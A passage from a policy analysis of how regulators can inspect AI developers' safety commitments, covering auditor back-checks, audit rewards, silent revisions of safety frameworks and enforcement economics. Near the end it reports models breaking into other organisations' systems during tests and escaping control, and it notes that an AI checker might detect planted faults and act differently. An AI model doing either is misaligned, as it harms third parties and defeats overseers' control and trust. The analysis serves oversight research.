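| Regulator assigns and a pool pays | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Suppose each back-check repeats a quarter of an audit and takes 65 person-weeks. Back-checking 37.5 percent of twelve developers each year would mean an average of 4.5 back-checks and take about 290 person-weeks, roughly a third of the AI Office safety unit's estimated capacity. At 12.5 percent, the unit would need under 100 person-weeks.

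An auditor that does most of its work honestly is harder to catch. If it falsely passes just one of the 40 provisions, a back-check that repeats ten at random has a one in four chance of including that provision. If the back-check then has an 80 percent chance of recognising the problem, d falls to 0.2. When the false pass protects the €1 million client relationship, the regulator would have to back-check every audit. It could reduce that share to 25 percent by always including the few provisions where a false pass would be worth most to the developer and drawing the rest at random.

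A large developer can also offer an auditor far more than the usual audit fee. If the developer gains €200 million by skipping a test, it could promise the auditor €20 million in other business. No back-check rate would then deter the auditor from dishonesty, because the auditor would lose only €4 million on average even if every audit were back-checked. The Illinois ban on financial interests might cover such a deal, but someone would have to discover it.

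### Choosing which reports to re-check

Suppose four auditors each examine three of the twelve developers, and one auditor falsifies all its reports. If the regulator back-checks four of the twelve reports at random, it will miss that auditor about 25 percent of the time. If it back-checks one report from each auditor, it will always include a false one. The regulator should choose which reports to back-check after all of them are in, so that no auditor knows in advance which of its clients will be re-checked.

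A regulator can use spare inspection capacity to check reports that look suspicious. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a warning sign. A regulator might look for an auditor whose clients' models keep scoring just under the level that would require stronger safeguards. This pattern alone doesn't prove false reporting, since companies may aim to comply by a narrow margin. Duflo and colleagues could rule out that explanation only because the back-checks showed no similar cluster.

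The back-checkers need to be independent too. Gujarat's engineering colleges audited a different class of factories, so they weren't competing for clients with the auditors they checked. The pool of people who can assess frontier models is much smaller, and a specialist who re-checks a rival's audit this year may want a job with that rival next year. If one firm audits six frontier developers, half of the total, the regulator may also hesitate to strike it off, because all six would lose their auditor.

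### Rewarding auditors for vigilance

Regulators can use back-checks to punish auditors for bad work, but they may also want to reward good work, particularly if thorough AI audits are expensive. Bova et al. (2024) explain in *Both eyes open* why paying auditors for each violation they find can fail.

In their model, each auditor chooses whether to invest in good testing methods. The government can't tell which auditors have done so, but AI companies can, and they know this before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. A company may always develop safely, never do so, or do so only when its auditor has invested in good methods. Unsafe companies move faster and are more likely to win the market, but they risk a disaster that destroys what they would have won. If an auditor catches an unsafe company, the company has to slow down.

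An auditor matters most when competition makes companies take risks that leave them worse off as a group. Suppose skipping safety work makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prizes are large. The companies would be better off as a group choosing safety once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 percent, but without auditors, competition keeps them from doing so until the risk exceeds about 78 percent. A good auditor can change what they do when the risk is between those two figures.

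Companies behave well under a good auditor, so an auditor rewarded for each violation would find nothing and earn no reward. Bova et al. instead recommend rewarding every auditor except those that evidence later shows to have missed unsafe behaviour. The table illustrates this using their assumption that, without government support, good auditing loses the auditor 1 unit, while poor auditing breaks even and detects nothing. The rewards and the 50 percent chance that the government discovers a miss are invented.

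| Reward scheme | Good auditor's profit | Poor auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −1 | 0 |
| 3 for every auditor | 2 | 3 |
| 3 for each violation found | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the auditor missed a violation | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the last scheme can make good auditing more profitable, and it does so only when the reward multiplied by the government's chance of discovering a miss exceeds the extra cost of good auditing. With a reward of 3 and an extra cost of 1, the government has to discover more than a third of the misses. If it discovered only 30 percent, a poor auditor would earn 2.1 and a good one 2. The scheme therefore depends on back-checks, incident reports or other independent evidence, and Bova et al. stress that the government needs strong monitoring capacity of its own.

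Paying auditors for the violations they find can still work if companies break the rules no matter who audits them, because good auditors then have violations to find. But in that case, the audits don't deter anyone.

The scheme has other limits. If good auditors detect little more than poor ones, companies have no reason to behave differently under good auditors. If the real danger is low, auditors may slow down useful development. The benefits also shrink when the market has around 10 AI companies instead of the 50 in the main model, which is a concern because there are about a dozen frontier developers. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 made no difference. When the danger is uncertain, private auditors do better in the model than direct government regulation because they better balance reducing risk against slowing companies unnecessarily. That comparison assumes the government can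 enforce the whole arrangement.

### Which checks to keep in public hands

Where a developer could gain hundreds of millions by breaking a provision, a private auditor may have too little to lose for back-checks to keep it honest. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and reaches a similar division of labour between public and private auditors. It finds that public bodies do more of the auditing where the information is sensitive, compliance is costly to verify, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. Where these factors are weaker, the choice of auditor depends more on who already has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently.

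They apply this separately to designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For example, a private firm might collect evidence that a public body then judges. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially "white-box" and "gray-box" tests, which examine some or all of a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private auditors could handle governance, security and "black-box" tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

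Other industries have long used private firms for security audits, but an auditor that learns how an AI developer protects its model weights holds very sensitive information, which is a reason to use a public body by Stein and colleagues' criteria. Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet American regulators had let Boeing certify nearly all of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes.

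Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. The AI Office's safety unit is far smaller, so it would have to either leave more of the auditing to private firms than Stein and colleagues recommend or test less.

A regulator could use the four assurance levels that Brundage and co-authors proposed in 2026 to help decide how much inspection to leave to outside auditors. A time-limited audit at the lowest level and a continuous audit designed to withstand deception might both find no violation, but the second finding deserves much more trust. Illinois makes auditors describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but it doesn't set an assurance level. A regulator could require each audit report to state its level, then concentrate its own inspections on whatever the audit couldn't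 have detected.

In the earlier example that combined shallow and deep checks of the hacking test, a private auditor could read the developer's records every year, leaving the AI Office to run only the occasional model test. The Office would then spend an average of about 4 person-weeks a year. If the auditor were dishonest and reported nothing it found, the Office would need 10.

### If software does the checking

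A shortage of auditors and inspectors would matter less if software could do most of their work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect future AI systems to run evaluations, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and send required disclosures. They generally take opposite sides on whether to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation.

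Cheaper compliance lowers the gain from violation (b) as well as the cost of inspection. Suppose €10 million of the €30 million a developer gained by skipping the hacking test came from saving staff and computing costs, and automation cuts those costs by 90 percent. The gain then falls to €21 million, and the deterrence threshold falls from 50 to 35 percent. The other €20 million comes from releasing the model sooner, and automation reduces that gain only if it also makes the test faster. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some compliance costs will remain. Paul Ohm, a law professor who makes a similar argument, expects the remaining costs to be smaller than they do.

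One proposal is "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can automate compliance with it cheaply enough. This protects small companies from expensive rules that arrive too early. But a dangerous model might arrive before the software needed to check it, and the developers best able to build that software may prefer that the rule never takes effect. A regulator could reduce both problems by applying a simple manual version of the rule until the trigger is met.

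O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that running such software properly could count as evidence of compliance. The regulator would then have to verify that the developer ran it on the right model, with the right settings, and didn't discard bad results. It would also have to know how often the software misses a violation.

One way to test a checker is to plant known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator can do this much more easily with software than with a factory. It could remove a required evaluation from test records, or alter a result, and then give the records to the checking software. If the software catches all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of faults like those. Lowering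 that limit to 1 percent requires it to catch all of 299.

These figures apply only to the kinds of fault the regulator thought to plant, and the regulator would have to repeat the exercise after each major update. An AI checker might also recognise planted faults and behave differently with real ones.

A flaw in shared checking software can affect every developer's results. If all twelve developers use the same checker and it can't detect a certain kind of violation, twelve clean reports are no more reassuring than one. Repeating the check with the same software would reproduce the error, so back-checks need a different method and people who can investigate what that method flags.

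## Keeping the inspection plan current when commitments are revised

An inspection plan can go out of date whenever a developer edits its safety framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Six of the developers published new versions between January and mid-July 2026: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Anthropic published five between 24 February and 8 July. By March, a checklist written for Anthropic in January would have included many commitments that the company had since dropped.

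### How much the promises change

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and coded 710 commitments. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

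Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers also added 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision.

Zhu then asked whether a reader could learn of each change from the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including additions.

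| How the developer's account treats the change | Weakened, removed or moved (187) | Strengthened (54) | Added (151) | All (392) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies it | 30% | 48% | 38% | 36% |
| Mentions only the general class of change | 37% | 22% | 35% | 34% |
| Doesn't mention it | 33% | 30% | 27% | 30% |

An inspector who relied on these accounts would therefore miss or misunderstand 64 percent of the changes. Developers left out changes that weakened commitments almost as often as those that strengthened them, but were more likely to describe the weakening changes vaguely. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the 64 percent figure to 71 percent.

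These numbers depend on difficult judgements. Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases, and was the only human coder. The other coders were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account identified a change or only mentioned its class. An earlier round of coding put the share of completely unmentioned changes at 53 percent instead of 30, and the 64 percent figure at 67.

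The failure rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a section counts as announced whenever the account identifies at least one change in it, only 49 percent of the changed sections fail the test. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries and drew no conclusion about developers' motives.

### The work that a revision creates

When Anthropic updated its framework from version 2.2 to 3.0, 60 of 69 commitments changed materially. Of eight items picked at random from the old checklist, only about one would still have matched what Anthropic promised. When Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, 16 of 39 commitments changed.

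To estimate the workload, suppose an inspector needs half a day to find the counterpart of each old commitment, and two more days for each changed or new commitment to rewrite the check, estimate the four quantities used to score provisions, and brief whoever will carry out the check. The last column of the table uses these assumptions, and the other figures come from Zhu.

| Revision | Commitments in the old version | Changed materially | Added | Person-weeks to update the plan |
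|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 60 | 26 | 41 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 24 | 57 | 37 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 | 60 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The 2026 revisions by xAI and Naver bring the total to about 147 person-weeks, more than a sixth of the AI Office safety unit's estimated yearly capacity. The unit could have carried out about 23 average checks in that time.

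Revisions also make inspectors' knowledge less useful. Zhu describes a framework that once named three councils and now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". An inspector who knew which councils' minutes to request would have to find out who makes the decisions now.

Revisions also make past inspection findings less useful. Across Zhu's twelve pairs, 57 percent of the existing commitments changed materially in a single revision. If each revision changed that share at random, only about 18 percent of commitments would be materially unchanged after two revisions. A regulator that pools several years of results to decide where to inspect would then be relying mostly on findings about commitments that have since changed.

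Some inspection findings remain useful after a developer revises its commitments. If an inspector found that a developer had skipped its hacking test, that finding is still evidence about the developer's habits even if the promise has since been reworded. The regulator should therefore label each finding with both the provision and the practice behind it, such as "tests for hacking ability before release", so that it can compare results for the same practice across versions.

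### Keeping track of versions

The inspector first needs a copy of every version of each commitment document. Version numbers don't reliably show when a document has changed. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without giving it a new number. Most of these edits were trivial, but one changed two of Meta's commitments. Among other changes, Meta's framework had covered models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the edit limited it to models that exceed them.

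A regulator can catch such edits by automatically downloading each framework every day and comparing its digital fingerprint with the previous day's. It should do the same for related documents. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its main framework to a separate compliance document, and didn't mention the move when it described the revision. An inspector who read only the main framework would have concluded that Anthropic had dropped those commitments. Anthropic has also removed three earlier versions of the compliance document from the website that hosts it, so outsiders can read the document's list of changes but can't check it against the old texts.

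Inspectors should judge a developer's conduct by the version of the commitment in force at the time. Suppose a developer promises to test its models every six months, and on 1 June changes this to every twelve. If it missed a test due in May, it broke its promise, even if the inspector arrives in September. It does not break its promise by skipping a November test that only the old version required. Each item on the checklist therefore needs a start date and an end date.

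Old versions of a commitment will matter for years, because the European Commission has at least five years to impose a fine. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The regulator will need to know what a developer had promised when the developer made those records.

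Software can compare two versions line by line, which works well for small revisions. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up text showed 15 edits, of which six were editorial and nine produced five material changes. An inspector could read those 15 passages instead of tracing all 60 commitments. After a complete rewrite, software would mark almost everything, and the inspector would have to trace the commitments by hand.

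The regulator then only has to re-score the commitments that changed, though even a short edit can greatly increase the inspection time needed. Meta used to promise not to release a model that its evaluations rated high-risk. It now promises to release such a model only if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Suppose an inspector could check the old promise in two person-weeks by comparing risk ratings with releases, with an 80 percent chance of catching a violation. Checking the new promise means testing the safeguards, which takes 20 person-weeks and has a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. If breaking either promise would gain the developer €30 million and being caught would cost it €100 million, the average inspection time needed to deter violations rises from 0.75 to 10 person-weeks a year.

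Other edits reduce the inspector's work. If a developer changes "will" to "may" in a commitment, it can no longer break that commitment, so the inspector can stop checking for the practice unless a law still requires it.

A commitment can also stop applying without anyone editing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the Code exempts a model from its security commitments if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A developer could gain an exemption because a rival released a more capable open-weight model. The inspector has to track the facts that determine whether a commitment applies, as well as its wording.

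### What developers must disclose about a revision

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties in SB 53, requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the law doesn't define "material modification".

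The 30-day window for publishing changes means a developer could change its framework on 1 June and publish the new version on 30 June. If it did something on 15 June that the old version prohibited but the new one allowed, it might argue that the new version already applied. A prosecutor would want evidence of when the developer adopted the change, such as dated minutes of the meeting that approved it.

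In the EU, the Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The Office can therefore compare the old and new versions without waiting for publication.

Inspectors shouldn't treat everything a developer tells the AI Office as a commitment. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories agree that information about their future developments and business activities is "subject to change". If a developer mentions a test it plans to run next year, that alone doesn't create a commitment that inspectors can check.

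A developer can justify a revision without revealing what it changed. Microsoft's changelog refers to "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but omits that Microsoft now discusses improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. One definition had set the threshold at AI progress substantially faster "(e.g. 2x)" than in 2020–2024. The revised threshold is progress substantially faster than "historical rates". Without the example of a doubling, an inspector would find it harder to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

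Longer explanations don't solve this. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words in its account of version 3.0 but failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Zhu found that developers whose accounts had more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, and that length mattered less, but this is weak evidence because there were only eight accounts to compare. California's law doesn't seem to have helped so far. Developers failed to identify 60 percent of changes in the three revisions before it took effect and 67 percent in the five after, though this is too few revisions to show the law's effect.

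Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, but would accept a marked-up copy of the text instead. The list would be more useful to a regulator, which can produce a marked-up copy itself in seconds. A marked-up copy doesn't distinguish important edits from trivial ones or show whether an edit weakened a promise. The regulator could also check a required list easily, by picking ten changes from its own comparison and seeing whether the developer had listed them. Failing to list a change that weakened a promise would itself be a violation.

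### When legislators revise the rules

Legislators also change what inspectors must check. The Digital Omnibus, a European amendment, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys now start on 2 August 2028.

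The amendment didn't postpone the duties of the model developers discussed here. It gave the AI Office more work by making it solely responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models. Two new bans, on sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. A manager who read only that the EU had delayed the AI Act might wrongly move inspectors elsewhere.

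New rules can also treat identical products differently depending on when they reached the market. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. This duty starts on 2 December for a system launched in July 2026, but applies immediately to one launched in September. The duties for high-risk systems start later, and generally won't cover a system already on the market by then unless its provider significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch systems early and avoid redesigning them, so inspectors need a record of launch dates and major design changes.

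More changes are likely. The final Code came with a request, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that the Commission set up a way to regularly update the Code's safety chapter. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology can advise the legislature to change which developers the law covers.

### Deleting a promise to avoid inspection

In the inspection games described earlier, a developer can either comply with a commitment or violate it. A developer that writes its own commitments can also delete one that inspectors are about to check.

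In the hacking test example, breaking the promise gains the developer €30 million, with a 60 percent chance of detection and a €100 million loss if caught. If the developer openly withdraws the promise instead, it keeps the €30 million but loses some customers and goodwill. The table shows the developer's most profitable choice for two sizes of the loss from withdrawing.

| Inspection probability | Average loss from violating | Choice if withdrawing costs €20 million | Choice if withdrawing costs €40 million |
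|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €12 million | Violate | Violate |
| 0.4 | €24 million | Withdraw the promise | Violate |
| 0.6 | €36 million | Withdraw the promise | Comply |

If withdrawing costs only €20 million, no amount of inspection will make the developer run the test. More inspection can still do some good, because customers and governments can respond to an open withdrawal but may never learn of a secret violation.

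Withdrawing a commitment costs a developer less on average if it doesn't announce the change. If a withdrawal would cost €40 million when noticed, but there is an even chance that nobody notices, the expected cost is €20 million. Requiring developers to list each withdrawn commitment could therefore lead this developer to comply at an inspection probability of 0.6, without a higher fine.

The regulator can also make deletion less rewarding by continuing to inspect conduct from before the change. If the developer skipped the test in March and deleted the promise in April, it could still face a penalty for the skipped test. A notice period of, say, 90 days would also help. If a weakened promise took effect only after that period and didn't apply to models already in training, a developer couldn't escape an inspection by editing its framework when the inspectors arrived.

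The best protection is a legal duty that still applies after a developer drops its commitment. A developer that signed the EU's Code must keep its framework "state-of-the-art", and Article 55 requires it to evaluate its model whatever the framework contains. SB 53 offers less protection. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A Californian developer can therefore drop a burdensome commitment if it publishes and justifies the change.

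### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's best-known promise shows how hard it is to tell why a company withdrew a commitment. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for them. A year later, in version 2.0 of its safety policy, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" in some of these cases. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

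Version 2.2 still contained a narrower pledge that if a model in training became as capable as one that required stronger security, Anthropic would pause until it had that security in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with a promise to delay development and release as needed to contain catastrophic risk if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

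Anthropic announced this change openly, saying it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment". This suggests that competition had made the old pledge too hard to keep, which would raise the gain from violation in the inspection model.

Fear of enforcement is another possible reason. SB 53 had taken effect in January 2026, so a Californian prosecutor could already sue a developer for breaking its own framework. But the AI Office didn't gain enforcement powers until August, and there is no public evidence that anyone was about to inspect this pledge. There is also no sign in Zhu's figures that developers in general responded to the new law by weakening more of their promises. Weakenings, removals and relocations made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72 percent in those since.

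Once regulators have done enough inspections, researchers could compare promises that inspectors had recently checked with similar ones they hadn't. If developers deleted the checked promises more often, that would be much better evidence that inspections prompt deletions than the timing of one company's decision.

### Should developers be able to take promises back?

One response to deletion is to lock commitments, so that a developer can strengthen them but not weaken them. The usual objection is that developers would then promise less in the first place.

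Suppose a developer can afford ten safety tests a year when competition is mild but only two when it is intense, and that mild and intense years are equally common. If the developer can revise its promise, it runs ten tests in mild years and two in intense ones, an average of six. If its promise is locked, it commits to five tests every year and accepts some losses in intense years. Locking the promise therefore lowers the average number of tests, which supports the objection.

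But tests may matter more in hard years, when developers are rushing. If a test in a hard year prevents three times as much harm as one in an easy year, the revisable promise is worth 10 + (3 × 2), or 16 units over two years, while the locked one is worth 5 + (3 × 5), or 20. If this developer would lock in only three tests a year, however, the locked promise would be worth 3 + (3 × 3), or 12. Whether locking helps therefore depends on how much developers would cut their initial promises and on when safety work matters most. Neither is known for AI developers.

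*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) argues for safety commitments that are voluntary but binding. Its model is a race like the one in Bova et al.'s study of auditors, where skipping safety work is faster but risks disaster. Before the race, two rivals can agree to work safely. A developer that breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment, but one that never agreed is not punished.

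When the danger is low, punishing all unsafe work can hold back useful innovation, and letting developers decline to promise avoids this. At middle levels of danger, where competition stops developers from working safely, voluntary agreements reduce unsafe work more than punishment alone. The developers that do best under these conditions work safely only if their rival has also agreed to, and they punish rivals that break the agreement. Refusing to promise brings no advantage, because these developers respond by racing too.

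This supports holding developers to promises they chose to make, but it doesn't address the objection that developers will promise less if they can't revise their promises later. Every agreement in the model contains the same promise, so a developer can't offer a weaker one or revise it later. Developers in the model also copy whatever strategy has been successful, while a real company may look several years ahead before it commits.

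Some frameworks already contain conditions like the one in the model's successful strategy. Anthropic's new promise to delay depends on its lead over competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Such conditions may make developers willing to promise more, because they don't have to fall behind a careless rival. These conditions also make inspection harder, because an inspector would have to assess a competitor's model as well to decide whether OpenAI was entitled to relax a safeguard.

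### Fixing the standards or fixing the inspections

Regulators can also have trouble keeping their own promises. A legislature might fix what developers must do but leave the number of inspections to each year's budget, or guarantee inspections while the standards remain open to political pressure. Ahmadzadeh (2026) compares these two cases in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics.

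In the model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm without knowing how clean the firm's technology is. The firm knows this, and wants a laxer limit than it needs. An inspection reveals how clean the technology is but costs money. The regulator can't impose fines, and the firm can shut down or leave if the limit is too strict.

A regulator does best when it can commit to both its standards and its inspections. It gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspecting them, inspects the middle group at random, and sets limits that drive the dirtiest firms away. If an inspection confirms that a firm told the truth, the regulator rewards it with a looser limit.

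A regulator that can commit in advance to standards, but not to inspections, can still do as well as under the best plan without random inspections, because it can set standards that give it a reason to inspect. Suppose letting a firm operate under the right limit is worth €10 million to the regulator, and an inspection costs €3 million. Inspecting would leave the regulator with €7 million, so if it could get €8 million by guessing a limit, it would skip the inspection. To prevent this, it commits to imposing an impossibly strict limit on any firm that asks for an inspection and doesn't get one. Skipping the inspection would then make the firm leave and the regulator would get nothing, so it inspects.

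A regulator that can bind itself only on inspections does equally well or worse than one that can also bind itself on the limit. It would like to keep the limit strict enough to drive away the dirtiest firms. But when it sets the limit for firms it hasn't inspected, it is tempted to relax that limit so that some of the dirty ones stay. To remove that temptation, it has to inspect some firms it would rather have driven away. The disadvantage disappears if every firm is valuable enough to justify the cost of inspecting it.

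Ahmadzadeh gives an example of each situation. The US Environmental Protection Agency enforces emission standards fixed in law, but it can't promise a certain number of inspections because Congress sets its budget every year. In the first phase of the EU's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, outside auditors carried out the required checks of companies' emissions, but the standard those checks were meant to support became too weak because governments gave in to industry and handed out far too many free permits. The carbon price fell almost to zero.

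An AI regulator that promised to inspect whether developers followed their own frameworks could face a similar problem, since the developers could relax those standards. A legislature could apply the model's solution by requiring any AI system the regulator hadn't tested to have safeguards so strict that no developer would release it. The regulator would then have to run the test or answer for keeping a useful system off the market. The EU has not adopted such a rule, and with the AI Office's present staff, it could delay many releases.

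The model differs from AI regulation in important ways. Its inspections are always accurate, and it has no fines, which are central to the EU's law and California's. The regulator also writes the standards in the model, while AI developers write many of their own. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier case for a binding inspection policy, which took the provisions as fixed. But if a legislature can fix only the standards or the inspection policy, the model favours fixing the standards. For AI, that would mean writing the most important tests into law before guaranteeing how often anyone will check them.

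## Planning for violations that no rule yet describes

An inspection plan can only cover what someone has thought to list. A violation can fall outside the list because the conduct is new, the company responsible doesn't meet the legal thresholds, or the requirement is new. The incidents of summer 2026 involved all three.

### Would a June plan have caught the July break-ins?

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Suppose the AI Office had written an inspection plan in June for when its powers began in August. The table lists provisions that arguably covered the break-ins and what an inspector would probably have checked for each under that plan.

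| Existing provision | Connection to the break-ins | What an inspector would probably have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | The models were taking cybersecurity tests at the time | Whether the developer ran the tests, and how well |
| Secure the model against attackers | The models were the attackers | Whether outsiders could get in |
| Reduce systemic risks, including loss of control | The models acted outside human control | Safeguards on models already on the market |
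| Monitor models used inside the company (in some safety frameworks) | Monitoring might have caught the models in time | Whether it covered everyday use by staff |
| Report serious incidents | The duty starts once a break-in has happened | Whether past reports were complete |

An inspector could have concluded that a developer was keeping its promise to test for hacking ability while the test itself was causing harm. Checking the developer's internal monitoring offered the best chance of finding the problem, because the inspector might have asked whether it covered test environments.

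Sampling records would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a report by the German technology site Hardwareluxx. If each incident involved one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. The inspector would have done better to ask, for each safety test, what harm the test could do and what would prevent it. A June plan would probably have sent inspectors close to the problem without giving them a reason to ask those questions.

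Lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covered the break-ins, a question Euronews raised in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act's exemption for testing before release doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that a model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

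If the official is right, developers had a duty in July that many lawyers didn't think existed. The duty to report such incidents is also uncertain. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that neither document binds companies or courts.

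The incidents also involved organisations that the rules may not cover. Punto Informatico reports that in a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen mentioned agents that had escaped the control of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. An evaluator that loses control of someone else's model may have no duties under Articles 53 and 55, and may not be on a list of developers to inspect.

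### When a violation comes back in a new form

Detecting a new kind of violation once may not be enough, because the firm may change its conduct after a sanction. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that first commits to a detection technology and a firm that then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and sanctions the harmful conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign its conduct so that the regulator has to detect the modified violation all over again.

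For example, a regulator might sanction a developer for testing its models with too little computing power to reveal dangerous abilities. The developer could then leave the wording of its commitment unchanged and use enough computing power, but give the models unclear instructions. The test would still understate what the models can do, and a check on computing power would no longer reveal the problem.

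Because sanctions are limited, the game has three possible equilibria: the firm complies fully, stops causing harm only once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning after every sanction.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how each can arise. Suppose a violation earns a developer €10 million a month, a sanction costs it €50 million, and a redesign costs €50 million. Let p be the chance each month that the regulator recognises the current version. A version then lasts 1/p months on average and earns €10 million divided by p. Ignoring discounting, the developer commits a first violation if these earnings exceed the €50 million sanction, which happens when p is below 20 percent. It redesigns if they exceed the €100 million combined cost of the sanction and the redesign, which happens when p is below 10 percent.

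| Monthly chance of recognition | What the developer does | Sanctions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Redesigns after every sanction | About one every two years | Continuous |
| 8% | Redesigns after every sanction | About one a year | Continuous |
| 12% | Violates until caught, then stops | One in total | About 8 months in total |
| 22% | Complies | None | None |

Doubling the chance of recognition from 4 to 8 percent doubles the number of cases without preventing any harm. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. They find that monitoring with AI can end persistent redesign, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. A regulator that measured its success by the number of violations found would think investing less than that amount was working.

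The threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper. If the cost of a redesign in the example fell from €50 million to €10 million, the regulator would need a monthly chance of about 17 percent, instead of 10, to stop the developer from redesigning.

A regulator without enough inspection effort to cross the threshold for every kind of violation should therefore cross it for some. In the example, two kinds of violation each watched at 6 percent would both continue forever. If the regulator moved all of that effort to one of them, watching it at 12 percent, that one would stop after the first sanction.

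Enforcement can also make redesign less attractive. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He said an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. If such an order added €25 million to the cost of each sanction in the example, the chance needed to end persistent redesign would fall from 10 to 8 percent, and the chance needed for full compliance would fall from 20 to about 13 percent.

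A regulator may also have the evidence without understanding it. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article about the same problem, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it, and argues that enforcement depends on how fast an agency learns new patterns. In the testing example, the records might show the unclear instructions, but an inspector would have to realise that the instructions served the same purpose as the missing computing power.

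### When false alarms use up the reviewers

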